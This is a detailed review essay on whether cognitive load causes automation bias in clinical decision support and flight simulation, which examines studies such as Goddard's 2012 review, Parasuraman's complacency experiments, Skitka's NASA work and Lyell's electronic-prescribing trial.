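# Cognitive Load and Automation Bias in Clinical and Other Decision Support

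## Automation bias, cognitive load and the claim that links them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Such aids, known as decision support, are software that alerts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include programs that interpret electrocardiograms, mark suspicious areas on X-rays, warn prescribers about drug interactions or alert pilots to a failing engine. People tend to perform better with such software than without it, but when it is wrong or silent, some make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

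A common explanation for these mistakes is cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited working memory and attention. On this view, an overburdened person has too little capacity left to check the aid's advice, and so accepts it. If so, simpler interfaces, better training and fewer distractions should reduce the bias, and professional and public bodies have recommended all three. The explanation is plausible, but it is a causal claim that only certain kinds of experiment can test.

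### Omission, commission and related terms

In breast screening, radiologists often read mammograms with computer-aided detection, software that puts prompts on areas that may be cancerous. The prompts are meant to catch what a reader overlooks, and the reader still decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how a reader may notice a moderately suspicious feature, see no prompt on it, and not recall the woman, even though the reader would have recalled her for that feature without the software. Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it is an omission error. In their own study of the software, Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others, which an average over all readers can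 hide.

A person makes a commission error by following a decision aid's wrong alert or recommendation. Electrocardiogram machines, which often print a diagnosis beside the trace, provide an example. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of printouts that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

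Both terms come from aviation research of the 1990s. Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight-monitoring task with an automated aid. They told the students that the aid was not completely reliable but the other instruments were. As Alberdi and colleagues recount, many students followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it, and students with the imperfect aid made more errors than students without an aid. Researchers usually measure automation bias by the same comparison, as the extra errors people make with a wrong aid compared with no aid. This measure excludes errors the aid did not cause, such as when a radiologist misses a tumour they would also have missed without the software.

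Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than is warranted, usually while busy with other tasks, as when a pilot steers by hand and neglects the gauges that an automated system monitors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The human factors researcher Neville Moray objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what are often faults in the tool. Alberdi and colleagues add that some omission errors involve no undue reliance. For example, a reader who has to explain away many false prompts may run short of time and not finish searching the image.

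Some experiments ask people for an answer before and after showing them advice. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one is called a negative consultation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 were negative consultations, about 7% of all assessments. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), found rates of 6% to 11% in four earlier studies of clinicians. These percentages look small partly because they are calculated over all cases, including those where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. In Goddard's own experiment with general practitioners, 5.2% of 520 cases were negative consultations,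 but the advice was wrong in only 156 cases. If all the negative consultations followed wrong advice, they occurred in about 17% of those 156 cases.

### Load, demand and effort

Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and work on at once. From the late 1980s, the psychologist John Sweller and colleagues built a theory of teaching around this limit. As IEEE's *Cognitive load* explains, the theory separates the load that comes from the complexity of the material itself (intrinsic load) from other kinds. Extraneous load, which the presentation adds, is the important kind for software design. A doctor who must weigh a patient's kidney function against four interacting drugs faces intrinsic load whatever the screen looks like. If the kidney result is on another screen and the doctor has to remember it while clicking back, the software has added extraneous load, which a better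 interface can remove.

The same task can also impose more cognitive load on one person than another. A chess position that fills a novice's working memory is a single familiar pattern to a master. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a randomised trial, cites earlier work in which experts experienced significantly less load than novices given the same amount of information. A display that overloads a trainee may therefore be manageable for a consultant.

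Researchers measure load in several ways, and the easiest is to ask people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, has six scales, including separate ones for mental demand and effort. Another common instrument is a single nine-point rating of mental effort, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992. Ratings depend on people's insight into their own work and usually come after the task. Pupil size gives a continuous record, since pupils widen as people think harder, but they also respond to light and emotion. A third method adds a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task is leaving little capacity free. The second task also uses capacity, so experimenters use it to raise load on purpose as well.

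These instruments differ in what they measure. Task demand is how much mental work the task requires, and mental effort is how much the person puts in. The two usually rise together, but they can diverge when someone uses an aid. A person who accepts a recommendation without opening the patient's record has put little effort into a fairly demanding task. A low rating can therefore mean an easy task or a disengaged person. A small pupil is ambiguous in the same way, because pupil size reflects the work someone is doing, not the work the case requires. Suppose the people who miss an aid's errors report low load. A researcher who treats the ratings as a measure of demand will conclude that the task was too easy to cause the misses, while one who treats them as a measure of effort will suspect that these people did not check.

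### How load is supposed to cause the bias

The argument is that task demand rises when the case is hard, time is short, a second task needs attention or the screen is cluttered. This takes up working memory and attention, leaving less for verification, which means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting on it. On this account, the person then accepts the recommendation, or takes the lack of an alert to mean that all is well. Goddard describes this as adaptive, because depending on a reliable aid under pressure improves performance, though the same habit produces new errors when the aid is wrong. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera identified the difficulty more narrowly as verification complexity, the mental work needed to check whether the aid is right.

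People may also skip the check when they have plenty of capacity, because checking takes effort and the aid is usually right. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a 2016 article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), starts from this preference for least effort and adds that it probably matters more under heavy workload and time pressure. If saving effort is the main cause, making the task easier may do little, because people won't necessarily use the freed capacity to check. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed an intermediate explanation, summarised by Alberdi and colleagues, in which operators know that the aid is unreliable but choose to depend on it to keep capacity for other tasks.

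Trust is another possible cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. As the review describes it, the design built up trust and did not vary load. These drops in accuracy overstate automation bias as defined above, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Trust cannot explain every case either, since Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias alongside reported mistrust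 of the mammography software.

People may also put in less effort because they feel less responsible when a machine is doing the same job, as they might with a human colleague. Goddard reports two studies in which making people answerable for their decisions increased vigilance and reduced automation bias. In another study, telling participants they were accountable had no effect, although those who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

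One incident in the ISMP article shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart after the event. A hospital admitted an elderly patient with new seizures and ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an anticonvulsant. A pharmacy worker typed "dil" into the order system, was interrupted, and then picked diltiazem, a heart drug, from the list. ISMP reports that a nurse fetching the medicine from an automated cabinet that night noticed that the screen did not match the correct handwritten entry in the medication record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient received one dose and by morning had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

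ISMP attributes both mistakes to automation bias. Cognitive load is a reasonable explanation for the pharmacy worker's mistake because of the interruption, though choosing the wrong line of a list is also an ordinary slip. Load explains the nurse's mistake less well. Overload is supposed to keep people from noticing conflicts, but the nurse noticed this one and then resolved it in favour of the machine. Trust in the cabinet would explain that decision, and so might the trouble of querying an order after the pharmacy had closed.

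### What a test has to include

To show that load increases automation bias, an experiment has to vary load, for instance by randomly assigning people to a harder or an easier version of the task. Comparing busy clinicians with idle ones is not enough, because the busy ones may have sicker patients or less experience. The aid also has to sometimes give wrong advice or miss real problems, since otherwise relying on it would cause no errors. Finally, the experiment needs a group with no aid at each level of load.

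The no-aid group is the easiest one for experimenters to leave out, and an invented example shows what they lose by doing so. Suppose clinicians look for prescribing errors, the aid flags none of them, and the clinicians miss the following numbers of errors per 100.

| Invented figures | No aid | Wrong aid | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 40 | 60 | 20 points |
| High load | 60 | 80 | 20 points |

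Load increases misses by 20 both without the aid (from 40 to 60) and with the wrong aid (from 60 to 80). The aid therefore adds 20 misses with or without load, so load has not made automation bias worse. An experimenter who tested only people with the aid would see only the increase from 60 to 80 and might report that it had. For load to have increased the bias, the figure in the bottom row for the wrong aid would have to be above 80.

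The conclusion can also depend on whether researchers subtract error rates or divide them. The wrong aid multiplies misses by 1.5 under low load and by 1.33 under high load, so the same data could support the claim that load reduces automation bias. A study should report all four error rates.

Experiments that count negative consultations use each participant's first answer as the baseline. Goddard considers this the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. However, it is limited as a test of the load explanation because participants must work out an answer before they see the advice, so it cannot detect people who would otherwise have relied on the aid alone.

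### The 2012 review and its 26% figure

Much of the later literature relies on *Automation bias*, a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. The review covered 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. It listed workload, task complexity and time constraint among the "mediators" of the bias, a term it used loosely for anything that seems to influence how strong the bias is. Its best-known result is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That figure comes from the systematic review, which Goddard describes at length in the thesis, although ISMP credits it to a 2014 paper by the same three researchers.

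The 26% figure is a relative increase in errors, pooled from four studies. In three, clinicians read electrocardiograms with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, which is a looser version of a no-aid control. Participants with the computer's output made the error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), against 172 of 407 (42%) in the control groups, an absolute difference of about 12 errors per 100 decisions. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), and the studies agreed fairly well, with ratios between 1.19 and 1.57. This is good evidence that automation bias exists in clinical work. It is not evidence about whether cognitive load causes the bias, because the pooled comparison was between people with and without the computer's output, not between levels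 of load.

The review's evidence on load is much thinner, and Goddard writes only that complex tasks and high workloads "are posited to" increase reliance. Several of the studies cited for this concern complacency in monitoring. One found that people prone to complacency reported higher workload and monitored worse, which is a correlation between ratings and performance. Another only suggested that time pressure could push users towards the aid. In a 2007 experiment, by contrast, performance improved as trials became harder, apparently because people inspected the data more closely.

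Goddard planned to test time pressure in the experiment with general practitioners but dropped the condition because only 26 doctors took part. The experiment still compared hard with medium prescribing scenarios. Difficulty influenced how often doctors changed their answers, but changing an answer is often right, and too few answers changed from right to wrong for a firm analysis of automation bias.

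### How the list of factors became standard advice

Later papers are less cautious. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) states without qualification that high workload, task complexity and time constraints make automation bias more likely. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, goes further and presents cognitive load theory as "the underlying mechanism" of reliance on AI. Health Education England's guidance for the health service on clinical reasoning and decision-making, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, is more tentative and names time pressure as a potential cause.

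The practical advice has a similar history, which can be traced through the ISMP article because it cites reviews for its advice on design, training and distraction. The article warns against too much on-screen detail and cites the 2012 review for what "studies have found". In Goddard's fuller account, that finding comes from one 2001 study of complacency.

ISMP again cites the 2012 review to support training that lets staff experience the technology's failures. The evidence in that review was mixed. Training reduced complacency more clearly than automation bias, and one study implied that it had no effect on the bias. To support reducing distraction, ISMP cites Parasuraman and Manzey, whose evidence on competing tasks concerns complacency. Their paper also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with ISMP's advice on training.

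More recent recommendations rest on other kinds of evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use three case studies, on driver assistance in cars, airliner cockpits and missile defence, to argue for user training and consistent interface design. Such case studies can show how an accident happened, but they have no comparison group. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare* (2024) derives its preventive measures from a literature review and a bowtie diagram, a chart with the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. Such a chart organises earlier writers' beliefs but does not test them. Yet *MDEF-AI* credits bowtie analysis with identifying time pressure as a primary cause of the bias.

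Public and professional bodies now give much the same advice. The European data protection paper *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends training for operators and a clear, intuitive interface. The Italian Society of Internal Medicine, in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, calls training essential to prevent or at least mitigate automation bias. It also wants AI to reduce doctors' cognitive workload, but to make care better and more efficient, not to remedy the bias. The advice on distraction has also spread by analogy. *Learning and distraction*, a study of medical education, recommends that hospitals and schools choose AI tools that batch their notifications. Its results concern how well visual cues help learners when other demands compete for their attention, not whether a doctor with fewer notifications would catch a wrong recommendation.

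## Missed automation failures in multi-task flight simulators

The advice to reduce distraction goes back to flight-simulator experiments in which people did some tasks by hand while automation did another. These experiments come closer to testing the load explanation than anything in the 2012 review, because some of them varied the number of tasks people had. Most of the experiments measure complacency by recording whether the person overseeing the automation notices a malfunction that it missed.

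### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In all, 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the multi-task experiment, each participant did three tasks at once over four 30-minute sessions. They manually tracked a moving target and managed the aircraft's fuel, while also overseeing an automated routine that monitored the engines. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

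The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed at about 88% for some participants and just over half for others, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, and those with changing reliability caught about 82%. In a separate experiment, participants had no manual tasks and only watched the engine display. They caught nearly all the malfunctions that the routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant.

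Detection depended on both the number of tasks and whether the automation's reliability changed. When reliability was constant, people detected nearly 100% of failures with one task and 33% with three. Among people with three tasks, detection was about 49 percentage points higher when reliability changed than when it stayed constant. With changing reliability, the manual tasks seem to have lowered detection by fewer than 20 points.

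The timing also suggests that load was only part of the cause. The manual tasks kept people busy from the start, but the gap between constant and changing reliability appeared only after about 20 minutes. Participants must have learned something about the automation by then. They can't simply have learned that it was excellent, because the constant condition included people whose automation missed nearly half the malfunctions throughout. Perhaps the other participants stayed aware that the automation could fail because its reliability changed every ten minutes, though the experiment does not establish this.

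The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the load explanation. The single-task and multi-task results come from different experiments, so the participants may have differed in other ways, and the comparison has no group without automation. The results are good evidence that competing tasks make people miss automation failures, but they do not measure how much load adds to automation bias.

Even the better routine in this experiment missed about one malfunction in eight, far more than would be acceptable in an aircraft. To address this, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). About half the participants who also had manual tasks caught the failure. This estimate is rough because each participant had only one failure to catch or miss, but the experiment is closer to the situation of a pilot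 or clinician whose system nearly always works.

### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain these results by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch them all. A neglected manual task soon goes visibly wrong, while an automated one usually carries on without help, so the person shifts attention to the manual tasks. The size of this shift depends on how much the person trusts the automation. That trust depends partly on their general attitude to machines and partly on how well and how consistently this one has worked. Each stretch without an obvious failure seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so the person checks less. When the automation fails, the person may be looking elsewhere, or may look at the right display without taking it in.

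This model accounts for both of the 1993 findings. A person with no manual tasks has nothing else to attend to, and a person whose automation keeps changing has less chance to come to trust it. On this account, complacency requires both load and some trust in the system. Parasuraman and Manzey apply the same account to automation bias. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

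However, the model is hard to refute. It allows for the effects of the person, the situation and the automation, and for interactions among all three, so it could accommodate most results after the event. Parasuraman and Manzey offer it as a heuristic framework for further research. It also has at least one rival. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance based on connectionist principles, in which networks of simple units typically learn by adjusting the links between them. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and handing control back to the operator from time to time. That doesn't show that people learn in this way, but it does mean that a fairly simple learning process could produce the same pattern of results without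 any judgement about whether the automation deserves trust.

More direct evidence about attention comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions about routes and separation. The controllers had to spot aircraft on conflicting paths, with or without a conflict-detection aid. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

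The comparison with manual work makes this a case of automation bias as well as complacency. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict tended to look less often at the radar display, which showed the traffic itself. At least some of them had therefore probably not gathered the information they needed, as the attentional model predicts. In other simulator experiments, people still missed failures after experimenters moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, so inconvenient layout alone does not explain such neglect.

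The eye movements do not show why the controllers looked at the radar less. They may have been busy with other aircraft or thought the aid made looking unnecessary. The first experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the load explanation, because the aid reduced workload and so should have left controllers more capacity for checking. Yet when a similar aid proved imperfect, they did worse with it than without it. Metzger and Parasuraman did not set out to separate these explanations, and lower workload with a reliable aid does not establish how hard the controllers were working when the imperfect one failed.

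### When it is reasonable not to check

Checking the automation less often is not necessarily a mistake. Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" partly because it can misdescribe sensible behaviour. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, because they can't watch every display at once. If the automation rarely fails, the best rate of checking may be very low.

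As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each malfunction shows on a gauge for 10 seconds. The operator loses 1 point on the tracking task for each glance at the gauge, and 20 points for each missed malfunction. An operator who looks every 10 seconds makes 30 glances in five minutes and catches every malfunction. One who looks every 20 seconds makes only 15 glances but catches half the malfunctions on average. The table shows the expected loss over five minutes when the automation leaves either one or four malfunctions for the operator to catch.

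| Operator's strategy | Points lost, one malfunction | Points lost, four malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Look every 10 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| Look every 20 seconds | 25 | 55 |
| Never look | 20 | 80 |

With the better automation, the operator does best by never looking, and so will miss every failure. With the worse automation, looking every 10 seconds is best. If a missed malfunction lost the operator 200 points, frequent looking would be best in both cases. This is a problem for all the simulator studies, because a student who misses a simulated engine fault loses very little. Neglecting the gauges could therefore be reasonable for the student even if it could be dangerous for a pilot.

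Before calling someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often checking was warranted and compare that with how often the person checked. It is not enough to count missed failures or to find that people with automation look less than people without it. Some neglect is rational, but a particular person's neglect may not be.

Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this comparison in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned penalties to the ways a person could divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task, and calculated the best strategy. It was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This can also happen in the invented example, where looking every 10 seconds is best whenever the automation leaves more than 1.5 malfunctions per five minutes. Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to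 earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty.

These results support the charge of complacency, but the same people monitored more efficiently over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency as the reason for their poor overall performance. If growing trust were the problem, monitoring should have deteriorated as people got used to a reliable system. They may instead have begun with a poor way of dividing their attention and gradually improved it. That explanation does not fit well with the 1993 experiment, where the disadvantage of constant reliability took about 20 minutes to appear. Any such calculation also depends on the penalties the researchers choose, as the change from 20 to 200 points in the example shows.

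### The same tasks with and without an aid

Both the attentional model and Moray's argument assume that people neglect the automated task because they have a better use for their attention. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that bears on this assumption. It compared students who had an aid with students who had none, using the kind of flight-monitoring task mentioned earlier and the same warning that the aid could be wrong.

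Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and respond when any of four gauges moved into a red zone. Some students received messages from an aid about these events and how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events in the session. The other students received no messages and had to notice every event themselves.

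Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The difference of about 38 percentage points directly measures automation bias, at least for omission errors. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six leaves 59%.) The unaided students had the same joystick task and more events to find for themselves, yet they noticed almost all of these six, so the demands of the task were not enough to make people miss them.

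Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. This was because they did much better on the events where the aid's messages were right. Anyone deciding whether to use such an aid would have to weigh this gain against the new errors.

Tracking did not differ significantly between the aided and unaided students, although the aided students should have tracked the target better if they had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. The aided students also did not report that the session was easier or that they had put in less effort. They missed far more of the unannounced events, and their only measurable gain was in responding to the events that the aid announced. This counts against the view that people with an aid merely shift their attention to other tasks, including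 Wickens and Dixon's suggestion that they depend on an unreliable aid to keep capacity free.

The evidence is not conclusive, because failing to find a difference in tracking does not prove there was none. The students may already have been tracking about as well as they could, in which case extra attention would not have helped. The questionnaire was also a loose measure of mental effort. Its effort questions were about whether students had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster on every trial, and a student could truthfully agree while hardly checking the gauges. Its difficulty questions covered nervousness and comfort as well as concentration. The results do show that an aid can produce many omission errors without making the task feel noticeably easier.

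The students with the aid also had six opportunities to make commission errors, when the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. They followed it in 3.92 of the six cases on average, and 23% followed it every time. The other group received no wrong messages, so it has no comparable figure. Students who made more commission errors tended to find the task less difficult, the opposite of what we would expect if overload had caused the errors. They also tended to agree that the aid made their responses more accurate and let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. These are correlations with answers given after the session, and students may have found the task easier because they had left the checking to the aid.

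In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a second person, a common safeguard where automation might fail, would reduce errors. Forty-eight students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as pilot and co-pilot. The pilot handled the joystick and buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch for events. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to omission or commission errors. However, the co-pilots also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through, so this was not a clean test of spare capacity.

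### Trust, workload and use among Army aviators

Students have no professional stake in a simulated flight, and automation has changed a lot since the 1990s. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance fell below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the four trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

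Aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, by about one point for each 10% increase in use, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automated tasks, and that this monitoring replaced some of the work they had handed over. Like Skitka's questionnaire results, this suggests that automation does not necessarily free mental capacity. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did have a lower workload with a reliable aid, so the effect evidently varies between systems.

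Trust had less influence on use than the attentional model might suggest. The aviators answered questionnaires about their general readiness to trust automation and, after each trial, their trust in this system. Neither measure predicted how much they used it, and they used it about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. People may not act on the trust they report, or both levels of reliability may have seemed good enough. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

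Workload did matter when the system prompted the aviators to hand over a task. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Ranes and colleagues interpret accepting prompts under higher workload as a practical way of managing limited attention, and this result supports the load explanation more than any other in the study. However, the prompts appeared when performance was already slipping, so accepting one may have been a good decision. Workload had no clear role when aviators turned to the automation unprompted. The type of task mattered instead, and they were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management, which need continual adjustment.

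Ranes and colleagues measured how often and for how long aviators used the automation, not whether they overlooked its mistakes. Aviators may accept more help under pressure and still check it, so these results cannot show that a higher workload led to more automation bias. Each trial also lasted only about five minutes, whereas in the 1993 experiment, the monitoring of participants with constant automation fell clearly behind only after about 20 minutes.

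## The direct test in electronic prescribing

The simulator experiments suggested that people neglect automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, asked whether automation bias also occurs without competing tasks. They looked for studies in which participants made errors with an automated aid even though the participants were able to check its output and to do the task by hand. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 met their criteria, and only six of those concerned health care.

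Some of the studies found automation bias in people who had only one task. The task was typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's output was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias seems to be related to the cognitive load of the decision itself, and suggested that efforts to minimise it might focus on reducing that load.

This conclusion rests on comparisons between studies, and diagnosis differs from monitoring in ways other than load, such as usually requiring more specialised knowledge. Few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than in a control condition. The review therefore gave reason to suspect load as a cause but did not test its effect. Lyell, Coiera and several colleagues then tested it in an experiment.

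### Verification complexity

The review's main idea is verification complexity, the mental work of checking the aid. Suppose a doctor is prescribing eight medicines for a newly admitted patient, and the software warns that ibuprofen is dangerous with the patient's warfarin, a blood thinner. The doctor can check this by looking for warfarin among the interactions listed for ibuprofen in a drug reference. If the software shows no warning, checking takes much more work because the doctor has to compare each medicine with the seven others and with the patient's allergies, illnesses and test results.

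The number of possible comparisons grows quickly as medicines and other facts about the patient are added. Three medicines and three other facts give 12 comparisons (three pairs of medicines, plus nine pairings of a medicine with a fact). Eight medicines and nine other facts give 100. An experienced doctor can dismiss most of these at a glance, so the difference in work is smaller than the difference in counts, but a beginner may not know which ones to dismiss.

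Verification complexity is a form of task demand. It could explain why people who only had to watch an engine display in the 1993 flight simulation caught nearly every failure, since they could check for one just by looking at the gauges. If the load explanation is right, more complex checking should increase automation bias even when people have nothing else to do.

### The prescribing experiment

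*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The students were supposed to prescribe everything except the unsafe medicine. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

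In three of the cases, the software correctly gave an alert only for the unsafe medicine. In another three, it wrongly gave an alert for a safe medicine and none for the unsafe one. In the remaining three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that the checking was off. Prescribing the unsafe medicine was an omission error, and leaving out the safe medicine because of the false alert was a commission error.

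The students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference, which they could also open from the alert. They were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the reference.

For each type of support, each student had one simple case, one complex case and one simple case with an interruption. Simple cases contained six pieces of information, including three medicines, while complex cases contained 17, including eight medicines. The interruption appeared while the student was reading about a drug. Before continuing, the student had to find three pieces of information, keep them in mind and use them to calculate a dose.

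The design therefore meets the requirements for testing whether load increases automation bias, which the 2012 review's pooled studies did not.

### Errors with correct, incorrect and no alerts

Incorrect support greatly increased omission errors. The last column below shows automation bias, the difference between incorrect and no support.

| Omission errors | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support | Automation bias |
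|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55 of 120 (45.8%) | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 33.3 points |
| Simple, interrupted | 46 of 84 (54.8%) | 8 of 98 (8.2%) | 92 of 116 (79.3%) | 24.5 points |
| Complex | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 11 of 120 (9.2%) | 90 of 120 (75.0%) | 26.7 points |
| All cases | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) | 28.7 points |

Commission errors increased even more, because students rarely left out the safe medicine unless an alert told them to.

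| Commission errors | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 of 120 (3.3%) | 5 of 120 (4.2%) | 83 of 120 (69.2%) | 65.8 points |
| Simple, interrupted | 5 of 84 (6.0%) | 1 of 98 (1.0%) | 69 of 116 (59.5%) | 53.5 points |
| Complex | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 77 of 120 (64.2%) | 51.7 points |
| All cases | 24 of 324 (7.4%) | 18 of 338 (5.3%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) | 56.9 points |

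Lyell and colleagues write that students missed "28.7% more" errors with incorrect support, but they mean percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate rose by 58%, from 49.1% to 77.8%. They also report that incorrect support increased prescribing errors by 86.6% and that correct support reduced them by 58.8%. Both figures are relative changes in all prescribing errors, including ones unrelated to the alerts, such as slips in copying a dose. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* misreports these figures as the software's error rates, 86.6% when it was inaccurate and 58.8% when it was accurate.

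The students sometimes went against the software. In 28 cases they overrode a correct alert and prescribed the unsafe medicine, often because the patient was already taking it or because it treated the patient's condition. Some students also rejected false alerts after finding that the drug reference did not list the problem.

Correct alerts prevented more omission errors than incorrect support caused. If these rates stayed the same however reliable the software was, the alerts would reduce omission errors overall as long as the software was correct in more than about 41% of cases. That assumption is doubtful, because people tend to check a more reliable system less. The calculation also leaves out commission errors, which in this experiment left patients without medicines they needed.

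### Complexity and interruptions

Complexity did not increase automation bias. For omission errors, the bias was 33.3 points in simple cases and 26.7 points in complex ones, the opposite of what the load explanation predicts. Lyell and colleagues also tested the effect of complexity separately with incorrect support and without support. The omission error rate in complex cases was 4.2 points lower than in simple ones when students had incorrect support, and 2.5 points higher when they had none. Neither difference was statistically significant.

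However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of complexity. Lyell and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of at least 25 points between incorrect support and no support. Testing whether complexity changes that difference requires comparing two differences, which is less precise. A rough calculation from the counts, treating the conditions as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of complexity on the bias from a 23-point decrease to a 10-point increase. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 24 points.

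It is also unclear how much harder the complex cases were. Students without support missed nearly half the errors at both levels of complexity, and Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may have been too similar. They contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. The easier version of that task had gauges with marked danger zones, while the harder version showed only numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. Remembering those values may have strained working memory more than a longer list of medicines that stayed on the screen.

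For commission errors, the extra information may hardly have changed verification complexity. A false alert named the medicine and the supposed problem, so a student could check it by reading one entry, however many other medicines were on the list. The bias in commission errors fell from 65.8 to 51.7 points, but largely because students without support left out the safe medicine more often in complex cases (15 times rather than 4). Omission errors are therefore the better test of the load explanation.

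The interruption did not increase automation bias either. Students missed slightly more errors in interrupted cases without support, but interruptions made almost no difference when the support was incorrect. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen and the students had no time limit, so they could easily pick up where they had left off. An interruption on a ward may be much more disruptive.

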